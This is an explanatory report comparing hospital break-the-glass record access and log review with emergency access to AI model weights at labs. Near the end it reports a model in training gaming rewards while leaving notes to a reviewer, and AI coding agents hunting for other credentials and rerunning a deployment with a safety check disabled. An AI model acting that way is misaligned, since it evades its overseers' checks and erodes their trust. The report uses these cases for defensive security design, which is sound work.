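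The hospital can test the rule on the old log before adopting it. The rule would have made 50 of the 60 overrides unnecessary. But if the clinic discharged 200 patients that month, the rule would have opened all 200 records to all five secretaries, who needed only 50 of them. Overrides open a record only when somebody wants it, so the hospital has to decide whether avoiding 50 prompts is worth opening 150 more records.

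Automated learning also has a more serious flaw, which is that an override log records what staff did, whether or not it was appropriate. If staff in one department habitually looked up colleagues' records and gave quality assurance as the reason, the software would find many similar accesses by many users and propose a rule to allow them. Adopting that rule would make the snooping permanent and remove it from the override log. Someone who knows the work therefore has to check each proposal, although this is far less work than reading the log, since one decision may cover thousands of entries.

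Some users on Hystad's panel wanted a much simpler solution, such as a single standard reason for opening any record or the option to create their own reasons. A standard reason would make the override quicker without changing how often staff use it, but the logged reasons would then be useless for finding missing rules. Hystad's panel also asked for the prompt to appear as soon as users try to open a record they have no access to. System administrators on a separate panel also ranked this among their top improvements, and it would save time without losing any information.

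Hospitals may also be able to avoid some overrides by letting outside clinicians read records themselves. One in five of Sørlandet's overrides was for an enquiry from the patient's clinician. In 2014, Norwegian law still barred direct access to records across organisations, so a family doctor who wanted to know what had happened in hospital had to ask somebody there to look. Norway has since begun to share documents through its national summary care record, the *kjernejournal*. According to *Evalueringsrapport for dokumentdeling i kjernejournal* (2021), the aims of sharing documents among health workers in different regions and organisations include reducing administrative work and strengthening privacy. A family doctor who can read the discharge letter herself does not need to call the ward, so the ward secretary does not need an override. However, the family doctor's access then needs its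 own rule, and somebody has to check whether she is treating the patient.

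## Stated reasons, log review and the detection of misuse

Break-the-glass access is checked only after it happens, so it protects patients only if the user gives a reason that someone can check, the log shows what the user did, a reviewer reads the log, and users who had no work reason for the access face some consequence.

Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* (2014), the Norwegian Auditor General's audit of four hospital trusts, gives the fullest account of how these steps work in practice. The auditors chose the largest trust in each health region: Oslo University Hospital, Helse Bergen, St. Olavs Hospital and the University Hospital of North Norway. They read the trusts' procedures, sent them written questions, and in April and May 2014 ran tests in four departments at each trust. In the tests, the auditors asked employees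 to open records, watched them do it, and noted what the system let the employees see. Sixteen departments are a small sample, but the auditors directly observed what staff could open, which a survey can't show.

### Reasons nobody can check

All four trusts required staff to state a reason when they used an override, but the systems accepted any word or character. Staff could also pick from ready-made reasons, but they told the auditors that these fitted their work poorly. Riksrevisjonen concluded that the trusts had little basis for checking whether staff had really needed the access.

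Andresen saw such a log at the unnamed trust where emergency access was the only override. In autumn 2009 he interviewed four people there, including the security manager and a senior consultant, who showed him a printout of recent entries. Users typed their reasons as free text. Some had written "idiot" or "qwert", the first letters on the keyboard. Others wrote vague phrases such as "health care for the patient", which are harder to deal with because they look like reasons but would fit nearly any access in a hospital. One entry on the printout came from an employee who had opened their own record, which the trust didn't allow, and explained that they wanted to test whether anybody was checking.

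A fixed list of reasons stops users from typing nonsense such as "qwert", but they can still pick from it without thinking. A 2008 project, which Hystad cites as Engum's, found that a third of the most frequent users at Rikshospitalet did this. In interviews for the same project with 17 staff who often used self-authorised access, about half found it irritating, and the other half said you get used to it. The second answer is probably more worrying, because a prompt that people click through from habit no longer makes them consider whether they should open the record.

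A reviewer may learn little even from an honest choice from the list. "Enquiry from the patient's clinician" doesn't identify the clinician, so the reviewer can only ask the user, who may not remember. If users also had to enter the caller's name, the reviewer could phone the caller, and a snooper would have to invent a call that the named person could deny. But staff at Sørlandet would have had to type a name about 110 times a day, and they already found the override cumbersome.

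### What the log misses

When staff lend their logins to colleagues, the log records the wrong name. The auditors heard of lending in three of the four Oslo departments and in one in Bergen, where it had happened several times until a reorganisation in 2013. St. Olavs was the only trust that required a personal card as well as a password. Nobody there reported lending, although one employee had kept the same password for nine years. Staff at the University Hospital of North Norway logged in with passwords alone and reported none either, so the audit can't show that the cards prevented lending.

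Self-authorised access is supposed to open a record to one user for a limited time, which ranged from one hour in Oslo to 24 hours at the University Hospital of North Norway. The tests showed that when one person at the northern hospital used it, the record also opened to other staff for the full 24 hours, through their normal access and across the divide between physical and psychiatric care. For example, if a secretary opened a patient's record at nine in the morning to answer an insurer, a curious colleague in another department could read it until nine the next day without seeing a prompt or giving a reason.

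The ordinary log would still show that the colleague had opened the record, but as a normal access. A reviewer who reads only the override log, as many do to save time, would see only the secretary's entry. Ferreira's model can produce the same effect by design, so that one doctor can open a record for a whole team. Here it went against the policy of the trust, which was the only one of the four to base its access rules on keeping physical and psychiatric records clearly separate.

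Staff could also learn a lot without opening a record. In the departments that used DIPS, they could see all of a patient's admissions and outpatient visits, including psychiatric ones, as well as referrals that might contain diagnoses. They could therefore find out whether a neighbour had been in psychiatric care without using an override. At the trust Andresen studied, there were no access logs for laboratory results, X-ray images, the specialist clinical systems or some of the medication information in the main record system. A clean override log therefore doesn't rule out widespread snooping.

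### Who reads the log

All four trusts said that log checks should be routine. The table shows the checks they reported to the auditors and the breaches of record-system rules they had registered.

| Trust | Checks reported | Breaches registered, 2011–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | Records of well-known people twice a year, and cases where patients were suspicious | About 6 to 15 |
| Bergen | Emergency access log every month, other checks now and then | 159 |
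| St. Olavs | About ten checks a year | 5 |
| North Norway | 45 checks in three years | 22 |

Oslo's staff made more than 100 million record look-ups a year. Riksrevisjonen found that none of the trusts ran systematic checks for snooping on its own initiative, and that detecting it would be almost a matter of chance. Bergen's monthly review was a partial exception, but it covered only the emergency override. Bergen registered 159 breaches and St. Olavs five, but these counts are a poor measure of how well their staff behaved, because three of the trusts, including both of these, had told their own managements that staff under-reported breaches.

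Norwegian regulations require a hospital to name in each record the person responsible for it, and procedures in Bergen and North Norway gave that person the job of ordering log checks. But none of the four trusts named anyone, so nobody had that job. None of the tested departments had checked logs on its own initiative, and most didn't know how to get them. In one Oslo department, a nurse was entitled to use self-authorised access, but neither she nor her two managers knew this, so the managers could hardly have reviewed her use of it.

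St. Olavs had heads of department review the access logs, arguing that only they could judge whether someone had needed a record. This is a good argument, because a central security officer can't tell whether a secretary normally handles letters for a particular clinic. But heads of department also depend on the people they are checking, and have little spare time. The trusts had already left them in charge of granting access, and the audit found that departments thought central management was responsible for keeping that access up to date, while central management didn't check whether departments did it.

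In practice, most checks start with a patient. Andresen's security manager guessed that patients prompted 80 to 90% of log analyses at his trust, and St. Olavs told the auditors that it had uncovered snooping through specific suspicions and tips from patients. Patients usually become suspicious because somebody knows something they shouldn't, so these checks miss a nurse who reads a neighbour's notes and tells nobody.

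### What a full review would cost

Staff at Sørlandet used overrides about 550 times a day. If a reviewer needed three minutes to read the reason for each one, look for an appointment or referral that would explain it, and decide whether to ask the user about it, each day's overrides would take 27.5 hours to review. A week's overrides would take about 193 hours, enough work for five full-time employees.

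The three-minute figure is an assumption, and a reviewer who had to phone the user would need longer. The table applies it to other logs.

| Log | Entries a day | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Sørlandet, emergency access | 3 | 9 minutes |
| Sørlandet, all overrides | 550 | 27.5 hours |
| Eight hospitals in central Norway, self-authorised access | 1,800 | 90 hours |
| Oslo University Hospital, all look-ups | 274,000 | 13,700 hours |

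Reviewing self-authorised access would take the staff of a small department. Nobody could read the full log, although the colleague in North Norway would have appeared only there. Better access rules would not reduce the review work much. If Sørlandet had turned every suitable reason into a rule, reviewing the remaining 345 overrides a day would still have taken about 17 hours.

A hospital could check a random sample instead. At 5%, Sørlandet's reviewers would look at 27 or 28 entries a day, which takes less than an hour and a half. An employee who snoops once would have a 5% chance of being sampled, and one who does it ten times would have a 40% chance of being sampled at least once. Sampling therefore works better against repeated snooping than against a single look at a former husband's record. The reviewer would also have to recognise the snooping, which is difficult if the stated reason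 is "quality assurance".

All four trusts told Riksrevisjonen that their methods were unsuited to detecting snooping, because reading logs by hand was ineffective with so many look-ups. The health ministry replied that broad access requires good logging and well-functioning controls. Together, these statements mean that the trusts were relying on a safeguard they didn't think worked. Riksrevisjonen recommended that the ministry and the regional authorities have suitable detection tools developed, and the minister promised to follow up with the regional authorities in January 2015.

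### Software that looks for an explanation

Software can shorten the reviewer's list by removing every access that other hospital data already explain. If a patient was admitted to the lung ward on Monday and a nurse there opened his record on Tuesday, nobody needs to ask her why. This resembles the treatment-based access rules in DIPS, except that the check comes after the record has opened, so a mistake in the data creates extra work for a reviewer without delaying care.

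*Preliminary validation of treatment relationship confirmed by event log applications* (Ristimäki, Pohjanvuori and Pätsi, 2015) describes how a Finnish hospital district used log-monitoring software to confirm treatment relationships after records had been opened. Finnish law requires the record system to confirm a relationship between patient and professional before it makes the record available, but the system couldn't always do this. The software compared events in the patient's care, such as referrals, bookings and admissions, with the unit where the professional was working on that shift and the log of who had opened what. If the patient, the professional and the event all belonged to the same unit or group of related units, the software treated the access as explained.

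The researchers tested it on logs from two days, one in June and one in September.

| Part of the hospital | Share of all log entries | Entries the software couldn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical departments | 41.2% | 1.9% |
| Non-surgical departments | 28.5% | 1.6% |
| Psychiatry | 12.4% | 2.5% |
| Emergency care | 9.2% | 3.2% |
| Radiology system | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Infection reporting system | 0.1% | 5.1% |

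Together, the unexplained entries come to about 2% of the log. That is an impressive reduction, but it could still leave many entries to review. If the software left the same share of Oslo's 100 million yearly look-ups unexplained, reviewers would face about 5,800 a day, ten times the daily number of overrides at Sørlandet. The comparison is rough, because a log entry in one system may not correspond to a look-up in another, and Ristimäki and colleagues, for security reasons, didn't publish how many entries they had.

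They stressed that the 2% was not misuse. They reviewed the unexplained entries from the non-surgical departments one by one, and the largest identifiable group came from medical support staff, who work for many wards at once and have no patients of their own. Others came from missing or wrong information about where someone was working. Better data and separate rules for support staff would presumably explain many of these entries. Emergency care will remain difficult because it brings together paramedics and on-call staff from other departments, and because staff there are most likely to need an emergency override.

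A more basic limitation is that the software clears anyone who has the kind of connection to the patient that it checks for, including a nurse who reads the psychiatric history of a patient on her own ward out of curiosity. The 98% are accesses with a plausible work reason, and some of them will still be snooping. The researchers couldn't estimate how many because they had no independent record of which accesses were improper.

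### Software that looks for odd behaviour

Other software looks for accesses that differ from normal use. Ristimäki and colleagues mention a 2011 project in which Boxwala and others used statistical and machine-learning models to score accesses by how suspicious they looked. Reviewers can start with the highest scores and stop when they run out of time, so the hospital can choose how many cases to examine. In doing so, it also implicitly decides how much snooping to leave uninvestigated. In an earlier project on radiology logs, Coleman and others found that analysis software improved surveillance but still required human intervention.

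Oslo University Hospital tried scoring look-ups in a pilot that ended in 2012, after smaller trials elsewhere in Norway. The pilot aimed to detect look-ups that breached the duty of confidentiality, according to the project's leader, Grimnes, in *Mønstergjenkjenningsprosjektet ved Oslo universitetssykehus*. Hystad reports that the project team wrote 17 scenarios, each a pattern of look-ups that might indicate snooping, and tested eight of them. Software from the company SAS compared each look-up with the patterns and gave it a higher score the further it departed from normal use. Of the about 7.3 million look-ups analysed, 150 scored especially high, and clinic managers pursued 29 of those further.

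A reviewer could go through 150 cases in a day at three minutes each, and would need only four weeks even at an hour each. The pilot did very well on workload, but it is harder to tell how much snooping it missed.

Staff surveys and interviews suggest that snooping is not rare. In Andresen's autumn 2007 survey of 395 Norwegian staff, 17.6% said they had at least once read patient information for reasons they didn't themselves consider professionally or ethically respectable, and 3.5% had done so in the past two weeks. In the 2011 survey at Oslo University Hospital, which ran the pilot, 13.6% said they had read confidential information without a professional reason. In a Swedish study of a university hospital, 40 of 41 interviewees said that colleagues did this, although they may have had the same few colleagues in mind.

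The gap between 13.6% of staff and 29 cases in 7.3 million look-ups does not show that the software missed nearly all snooping, because the survey counted people who had ever snooped, while the pilot counted look-ups in a limited period. A nurse who looked up her cousin once, years earlier, would be counted in the 13.6%, but her look-up was probably not in the pilot's data.

The two-week figure of 3.5% allows a fairer comparison. In a hospital with 10,000 staff, it would mean 350 people. The pilot's 7.3 million look-ups are nearly four weeks' worth at the volume Oslo later reported for the whole trust. On these figures, 29 cases would be a small fraction of the snooping. But the figures are uncertain, because the 3.5% rests on about 14 people, who worked all over Norway and in only three professions, and 43% of those who received the form didn't answer. People who snoop may have been less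 willing to reply, or may have lied in their replies, and in either case the true rate would be higher.

The pilot probably missed a lot of snooping, but the surveys can't show how much or why. The team tested only about half of its scenarios. A high score threshold keeps the list short but drops cases that a lower one would have caught. Some snooping doesn't look odd, like that of the nurse on her own ward. Some of the 29 cases may not have been snooping, since a case that reaches a manager can still have an innocent explanation.

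A hospital could estimate how many improper look-ups it misses by having people review a random sample of those that scored low, but the sample would have to be large. If a reviewer checked 3,000 look-ups, which would take 150 hours, and found nothing improper, the hospital could be fairly confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. There could still be as many as 7,300 improper look-ups among the 7.3 million.

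The pilot's final report concluded that random spot checks were not enough to control snooping because there were so many look-ups. In June 2013 Norway's national body for hospital computing decided to develop a common method based on statistical analysis of logs. When Riksrevisjonen's auditors visited the following spring, all four trusts referred to this project, whose final report was due in March 2015.

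### What happens to people who are caught

Section 21a of Norway's Health Personnel Act forbids staff to read, search for or otherwise obtain confidential patient information except to care for the patient, to administer that care, or with specific legal authority. Reading the information without one of these grounds breaks the law even if the reader never tells anyone. Helsetilsynet, the national health supervisor, quotes the section in a presentation on patient safety and record systems.

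Consequences for snooping seem to have been rare. In Andresen's survey, four respondents said that a security, IT or privacy officer had asked them to justify an access, and one said that a manager had. About 70 respondents had snooped. Even if all five of those questioned had snooped, which the survey doesn't show, more than nine in ten snoopers had never been asked to justify an access. The senior consultant Andresen interviewed had twice received a complaint from a patient about a colleague. In one case, the log contained little to suggest that anything had happened. In the other, he informed the patient and the doctor, and there were no sanctions.

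The University Hospital of North Norway was the only trust in the audit that could say what action it had taken over its registered breaches. It had dismissed two people and given nine a written warning. The other three trusts had no overview of such actions, and Bergen told the auditors that it didn't want a central one because managers kept the documents in each employee's personnel file. Keeping them there protects the employee's privacy, but the trust then can't tell its staff how often people are caught or what happens to them, and penalties can't deter people who don't know about them.

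The log itself changes what staff do. In Andresen's survey, 15.6% of respondents had at some point refrained from reading something because they worried that the system might log it, or disliked the thought. Of these, 76.7% had refrained from reading information they didn't need, as the hospital would wish, but 35.9% had refrained from reading something they thought they should have read, and some had done both. Andresen puts those who had refrained from reading something they thought they should have read at 5.1% of all respondents, although 35.9% of 15.6% is 5.6%.

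The log had kept about 12% of respondents from snooping and about 5% from doing part of their job. Whether this is a good trade depends on what they didn't read, which the survey didn't cover. One missed allergy could matter more than many records opened out of curiosity. The 14.7% in the Oslo survey isn't directly comparable, because it includes everyone who agreed even slightly that this had happened to them.

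The fear seems out of proportion to the checking, since few respondents had ever had to explain an access. Unclear rules may partly explain this. At Andresen's trust, a doctor who had referred a patient to another department was not allowed to read the record afterwards to learn the outcome, because the trust didn't count a doctor's own learning as a work need. Many staff disagreed. A doctor who isn't sure what the rules allow may avoid a record she is entitled to read, particularly if she expects the first question about it to come from the security manager.

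The consultant at that trust handled poor entries more mildly. When he found a useless reason in the emergency access log, the employee's manager asked for an explanation and told the employee what a proper reason looked like. This takes a few minutes, is unlikely to deter anyone from opening a record they need, and improves the reasons that the next reviewer will read. But somebody has to read the log to find the entry, and the trust had too many emergency accesses to follow them all up.

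## Emergency access to model weights at AI labs

The weights of an AI lab's models are also something that most staff never need to open but that someone may need to reach quickly. A large model's weights take up several terabytes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, all publish information about how they protect their weights, but the level of detail varies widely.

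### Why a copy is worse than a login

When a model runs on a lab's own servers, the lab can screen requests and answers, keep a log and close abused accounts. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that these controls don't apply when a thief runs a stolen copy on other computers. The model's trained refusals don't help much either, because the thief can train the model further. Google DeepMind (2025) notes that access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards".

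A lab also can't get back a copy of its model weights once someone has taken one. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The contractors had been able to reach Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, but Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Closing off the access was enough because the contractors hadn't taken any weights. If they had, they could have kept running the model on their own copy.

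Even with access only through an interface, the contractors kept the answers they received, and a competitor can train its own model on a large enough collection of answers. Anthropic counts such an attempt as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts and clearly improves the competitor's model, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog rud.is. The competitor's model would still be only an imitation of the one a thief would get by stealing the weights.

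In a policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) defines a "critical safety incident" to include both unauthorised copying and malicious modification of a model's weights. An emergency permission to replace a model's files therefore needs protection even if the person holding it can't read them.

### Who needs contact with the weights

Most people who use a model never have access to its weights. A customer sends text to a server that has loaded the weights, and the server sends back only the answer. Most of the lab's own employees use the model the same way.

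Training requires closer contact with the weights, but mainly by software. A training job reads the latest saved version of the model, adjusts the weights and saves a new version. A researcher who wants to fine-tune the model or study its internal workings needs a program to process the weights, but she usually needs only the results, not the files. The engineers who maintain the storage and computing clusters have the closest contact, because permission to repair a system often includes permission to read what is on it.

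Access to a model involves three powers: using it through an interface, operating it (starting it, stopping it, and choosing which saved version it loads), and reading its weights in a form that somebody could copy elsewhere. A lab can grant any of these without the others if it builds the tools to do so. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers convenient tools "without direct access to model weights" and to remove permanent high-privilege access. Those plans are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It didn't say how many there had been or how many were left.

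Automated accounts belong in that count because whoever controls a program has its access. An August 2026 investigation at OpenAI by the evaluation group METR showed that AI agents as well as staff now act inside lab systems. Anthropic plans to watch for concerning behaviour by insiders "both human and AI".

Anthropic offers its main models directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and requires outside partners to have their own access approval for model deployments. The response to an emergency at one of these partners may have to go through the partner's engineers and rules.

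### What the labs say they do

In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on securing model weights that sorted defences into five levels according to the attackers they should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. AI labs have since used the scale in their own rules. In February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended security levels for the capabilities it considers dangerous. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026, sets a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which is RAND's second level with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. An analysis titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the higher bar but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

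According to Anthropic, an engineer who needs access to model weights must verify their identity with a physical security key and give a justification. A second person must approve the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically. Someone who takes over the engineer's account would therefore still need another person's approval. By February 2026, Anthropic also required privileged cloud accounts to reauthenticate every hour, and its systems rejected sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even when the credentials were valid. Anthropic redacted part of its description of the second-person approval for public safety reasons.

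Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. Copying a two-terabyte model takes 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, almost two days at 100 megabits, and about two and a half weeks at 10 megabits, which gives the security team much longer to notice. These speeds are illustrative, since Anthropic hasn't published its limits. It called the control preliminary in May 2025, and by August 2026 it had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. The limit would also apply to an engineer who urgently had to move weights out of a failing data centre, unless the lab had prepared a route for emergencies.

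Anthropic aims these protections at criminals, activists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excludes "sophisticated insiders", a term it defines to include anyone who has permanent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Everyone entitled to use an emergency route would fall under that definition. The second approver and the log still apply to them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its defences would stop them.

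The 2025 report also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the next steps. Some exceptions are normal when a company introduces more than 100 new controls, but the report doesn't include how many there were or whether any concerned weights.

Anthropic thought in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep model weights on networks with no outside connection. An engineer at home who needed emergency access would then have to travel to the building. By May 2026, early discussions had left the company sceptical that isolating the networks was feasible within one to two years, though it still planned to finish the first phase of the work.

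The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capabilities, and also during development if the capabilities are "Critical". In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has sections on security and on responding to critical incidents. OpenAI (2026) presents it as an explanation of how its practices fit new Californian and European requirements. After an incident during testing that summer, OpenAI began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company was also tightening network access and permissions across its research systems and had paused its largest planned training run of one type.

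### Which emergencies need readable weights?

Neither Anthropic's 2025 report nor the list of controls in its February 2026 report describes a separate route for emergency access. There may not be one, or it may be described in the redacted parts. The problems below can occur at any company that trains and runs large models.

| Emergency | What would fix it | Must a person read the weights? |
|---|---|---|
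| A new version fails after release | Send users back to the previous version | No |
| A saved version is corrupted | Load an earlier one | Only if no good copy is left |
| A released model behaves dangerously | Roll back or stop the service | No |
| The approver can't be reached | Another approver | Depends on what the request was for |
| The approval system is down | Repair it or go around it | No, but whoever repairs it may gain the power to |

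Suppose a new version of a model starts returning errors at two in the morning. The previous version's weights are still in storage, and the servers can load them as they did the day before. The engineer on call can switch back without seeing the weights, using a command that sets which version the servers load. The command can be restricted to versions the lab has approved.

A corrupted version takes a little more work. During training, the lab regularly saves the model's current state, called a checkpoint. Software can detect damage by calculating a short fingerprint of each file and comparing it with the one it recorded when it saved the checkpoint. If they differ, the training job can go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the lost work. Someone might have to open the files if every copy were damaged, or to find out what caused the damage. But the investigation can usually wait until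 the service is running again, when the investigator can use the normal route with a second approver.

Anthropic has described a rollback of this general kind. In February 2026 it noticed that Mythos Preview, then still in training, was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. It discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint from before the model picked up the habit. The files weren't damaged, and staff could see the problem by reading the model's answers, which included notes in its code to a reviewer whom nobody had mentioned. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anybody had to open the weights to decide on the rollback.

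Stopping a model is probably the most urgent power, and it doesn't put the weights at extra risk. A mistaken shutdown annoys customers and may harm people who depend on the service, but the lab can restart the model. The lab could therefore let one on-call person stop a model immediately and ask for the reasons afterwards. Requiring two approvals first would protect revenue more than the weights. A shutdown doesn't help once a copy of the weights has left the lab.

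Moving weights out of a failing data centre is an awkward case because it requires copying them. Software can copy the weights from one approved location to another without showing them to anyone, but Anthropic's systems block writing weights to storage outside the company's own boundary, so someone would have to approve the destination before the emergency.

A lab can avoid most overrides for an absent approver by keeping several approvers on a duty roster. A failure of the approval system itself is harder to handle, because nobody can then approve anything. Anyone able to repair that system can usually also change who has access to what, and so could give themselves access to the weights. Even if a lab's other emergency permissions all exclude reading the weights, emergency permission to repair the approval system still amounts to permission for everything.

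### How Google breaks the glass

Large computing firms have dealt with emergency access for years. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, is a chapter in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a book by Google staff. It defines a breakglass mechanism as one that bypasses the authorisation system completely in an emergency. Such a mechanism is typically used when a bad update locks out people who should have access. Hospitals use the term more broadly, to cover emergency access, self-authorised access and sensitive-chart warnings.

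Barrett and colleagues recommend giving breakglass access only to the team responsible for keeping the service running, closely monitoring every use, and regularly testing the mechanism. Google normally gives nobody extra trust for being on the company's network, but it makes an exception for breakglass access from "panic rooms", whose physical security makes up for the trust placed in their location.

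Going around the system is the last resort, and most urgent work at Google follows a milder route. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (2024) describes it roughly like this:

1. An engineer is eligible for a powerful role but doesn't hold it. When something breaks, she requests temporary membership.
2. She gives a business justification. For sufficiently sensitive services, it must refer to a production emergency that is going on at the time.
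3. Another authorised person approves the request.
4. She holds the role for a limited time, typically less than a day.
5. For the most sensitive roles, somebody audits each grant by hand afterwards, partly to find out how Google could avoid needing it again.

In many cases the administrator sends commands through a "safe proxy", a program that runs only a defined set of them, instead of working on the service directly. The proxy may show how much memory a service uses without anyone's approval, but it requires a second person's approval to delete a file. Barrett and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for an emergency rollback that no existing tool can perform. The administrator can improvise, but colleagues may have to approve each command, she can reach only the machines concerned, and her computer may have no internet connection. This would suit the two-in-the-morning case at a lab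 well, because the engineer could try unusual repairs on a server that holds weights but would have nowhere to send the weights.

Google requires a second person for all access, except that an engineer may open a session on a machine alone if the company has locked itself out. Google keeps the keys for these emergency sessions offline on tamper-resistant hardware and logs complete transcripts of the sessions.

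Microsoft advises companies that use its identity service, Entra, to keep at least two emergency accounts in case of a lockout. These accounts permanently hold the highest administrator role and don't belong to any particular person, so one lost phone or one resignation can't lock a company out. Microsoft also recommends storing their credentials securely, raising an alert at every sign-in and testing the accounts regularly. As with a shared login, the sign-in record doesn't show who used the account, so the company needs a second record, such as a list of who opened the safe holding the credentials. Google Cloud also tells its customers to set up last-resort access before an outage, and lists this first among its recommended steps.

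### Approvers and reviewers

A second approver helps only if she can refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to turn down a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over her desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals. They also prefer approvals for one specific action, such as "load version 12", because an approver can't know what someone will do with "administrator access until morning".

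The same goes for the log. If it records individual commands, a reviewer can see what the engineer did. If it records only that she opened a session on a powerful machine, the entry doesn't show whether she restarted a server or copied the model weights, and the reviewer has to work through a transcript that may be very hard to follow.

Google ties justifications for access to a bug, ticket or customer case number, so software can check whether the case exists and concerns the data the engineer opened. Norwegian hospitals, by contrast, accepted any typed character as a reason. A ticket number doesn't prove that the access was necessary, but it gives the reviewer a starting point. Barrett and colleagues call this kind of justification key to auditing at Google's scale.

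Teams at Google usually review their own breakglass use, for example by going over the past week's cases at a weekly meeting. Colleagues know the work and can tell when someone keeps opening something she doesn't need. Each case may also show that an ordinary tool is missing, and discussing it puts some pressure on the team to build one. A central group looks for outside attackers, whose traces may be spread across many teams. Barrett and colleagues think this all depends on a culture that takes audits seriously, without which breakglass use can become "an everyday occurrence".

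### No published counts

Google calls temporary grants for its most sensitive production roles "exceedingly rare" but gives no figure. It offers some support by saying that grants for its most security-critical services are few enough for a security team to check every one. But it was describing its production systems in general, so this isn't direct evidence about how DeepMind's staff reach model weights.

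Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't publish how often staff request access to weights, how often an approver refuses, how many requests are urgent or how often anyone uses an emergency route, so outsiders can't tell whether the second approver sees a few requests a month or hundreds a day.

Anthropic does publish figures for a related task, monitoring AI coding agents. In February 2026 its automated monitoring was flagging about 10,000 cases a week, which software then filtered and summarised, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts. By August about 50 a week were selected for people to read, according to rud.is. Anthropic also admitted that employees who check agents' commands before they run almost never find anything malicious, "leading to a low level of user caution". People who approve access to model weights could also become less cautious if they had to approve many harmless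 requests, and a count would help show whether they do.

Anthropic says it redacts its security plans partly to avoid revealing too much about its current protections to attackers. It shows the full version to all full-time employees, the board and the trust that helps to oversee the company. The risk of helping attackers is a stronger reason to withhold a network diagram than a monthly count of emergency access. A thief would learn little from the count, although a very high one might suggest that reviewers had too many cases to handle. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a compromise for indicators of insider threats, which labs would mostly submit to regulators in confidence.

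Incident reports wouldn't reveal overuse of emergency access. Anthropic's proposed definition of a critical safety incident covers model weights that someone takes without authorisation or maliciously alters. If a lab's engineers used emergency access 50 times a day for routine debugging, with approval each time, the lab would have no theft or sabotage to report.

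## Does the hospital evidence apply to AI labs?

Without published counts from the labs, outsiders can only judge from other fields whether staff are likely to overuse emergency access to model weights. Hospitals are the best-documented comparison. The argument for applying their experience to labs has four premises:

1. When a control blocks legitimate urgent work, skilled staff get round it.
2. An override that is easy to use and that nobody reviews absorbs routine work.
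3. Staff who handle model weights face similar pressure.
4. Routine use of an override on weights would be at least as harmful as it is in a hospital.

If all four are true, labs should expect the use of emergency access to become gradually more routine, count how often staff use it, and design it so that routine use does little damage.

### Do blocked staff get round controls?

Many hospital staff work around security controls, as the cups over proximity sensors and the passwords taped to devices showed. Three of the researchers who collected those examples, Blythe, Koppel and Smith, had already argued in *Circumvention of Security* (2013) that people who break security rules are often good employees trying to do their jobs. Koppel and colleagues say that article was about workarounds in general. *Mismorphism* (Smith, Koppel and colleagues, 2015) reported "endemic circumvention" in power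 and finance as well as health care. That finding came mainly from talking to users, which helps explain why people bypass a control but is a poor way to learn how many obey it.

By contrast, Cloudflare's account of two outages in 2025 mentions delays but no workarounds, even though skilled engineers had urgent, legitimate work to do. Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for other companies' websites, failed for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November. On 5 December it stopped serving 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. *Code Orange* (2025), the company's account, reports that its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, and that some internal tools were down because they depended on the parts that had failed.

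Afterwards Cloudflare loosened the control. Its break-glass routes had reached few tools, and only a handful of people had been able to use them. By May 2026, the company had built backup authorisation for 18 key services to make the routes more widely available in an outage. Sørlandet hospital trust had also widened access in response to complaints. So some staff wait or go without rather than bypass a control that gets in their way, and their complaints may then persuade the organisation to change its rules. For model weights, officially widened access could matter more than workarounds, because it lasts after the emergency and nobody regards it as a breach.

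AI agents bypass controls too. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, gives examples adapted from an internal log of incidents. One agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Another repeated a failed deployment with the safety check switched off. Anthropic chose these examples to explain a product that blocks such actions, and they don't show how often agents do this. But some accounts with access to a lab's weights belong to programs, so a lab can't assume that only tired or hurried people will look for workarounds.

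### Do easy overrides absorb routine work?

The closest hospital evidence is that staff at the unnamed Norwegian trust, where emergency access was the only override, used it for routine work, while emergency access stayed rare at hospitals with a second override. Staff therefore seem to use an override for routine work when it is the easiest way to do a common task, though not every override is the easiest way.

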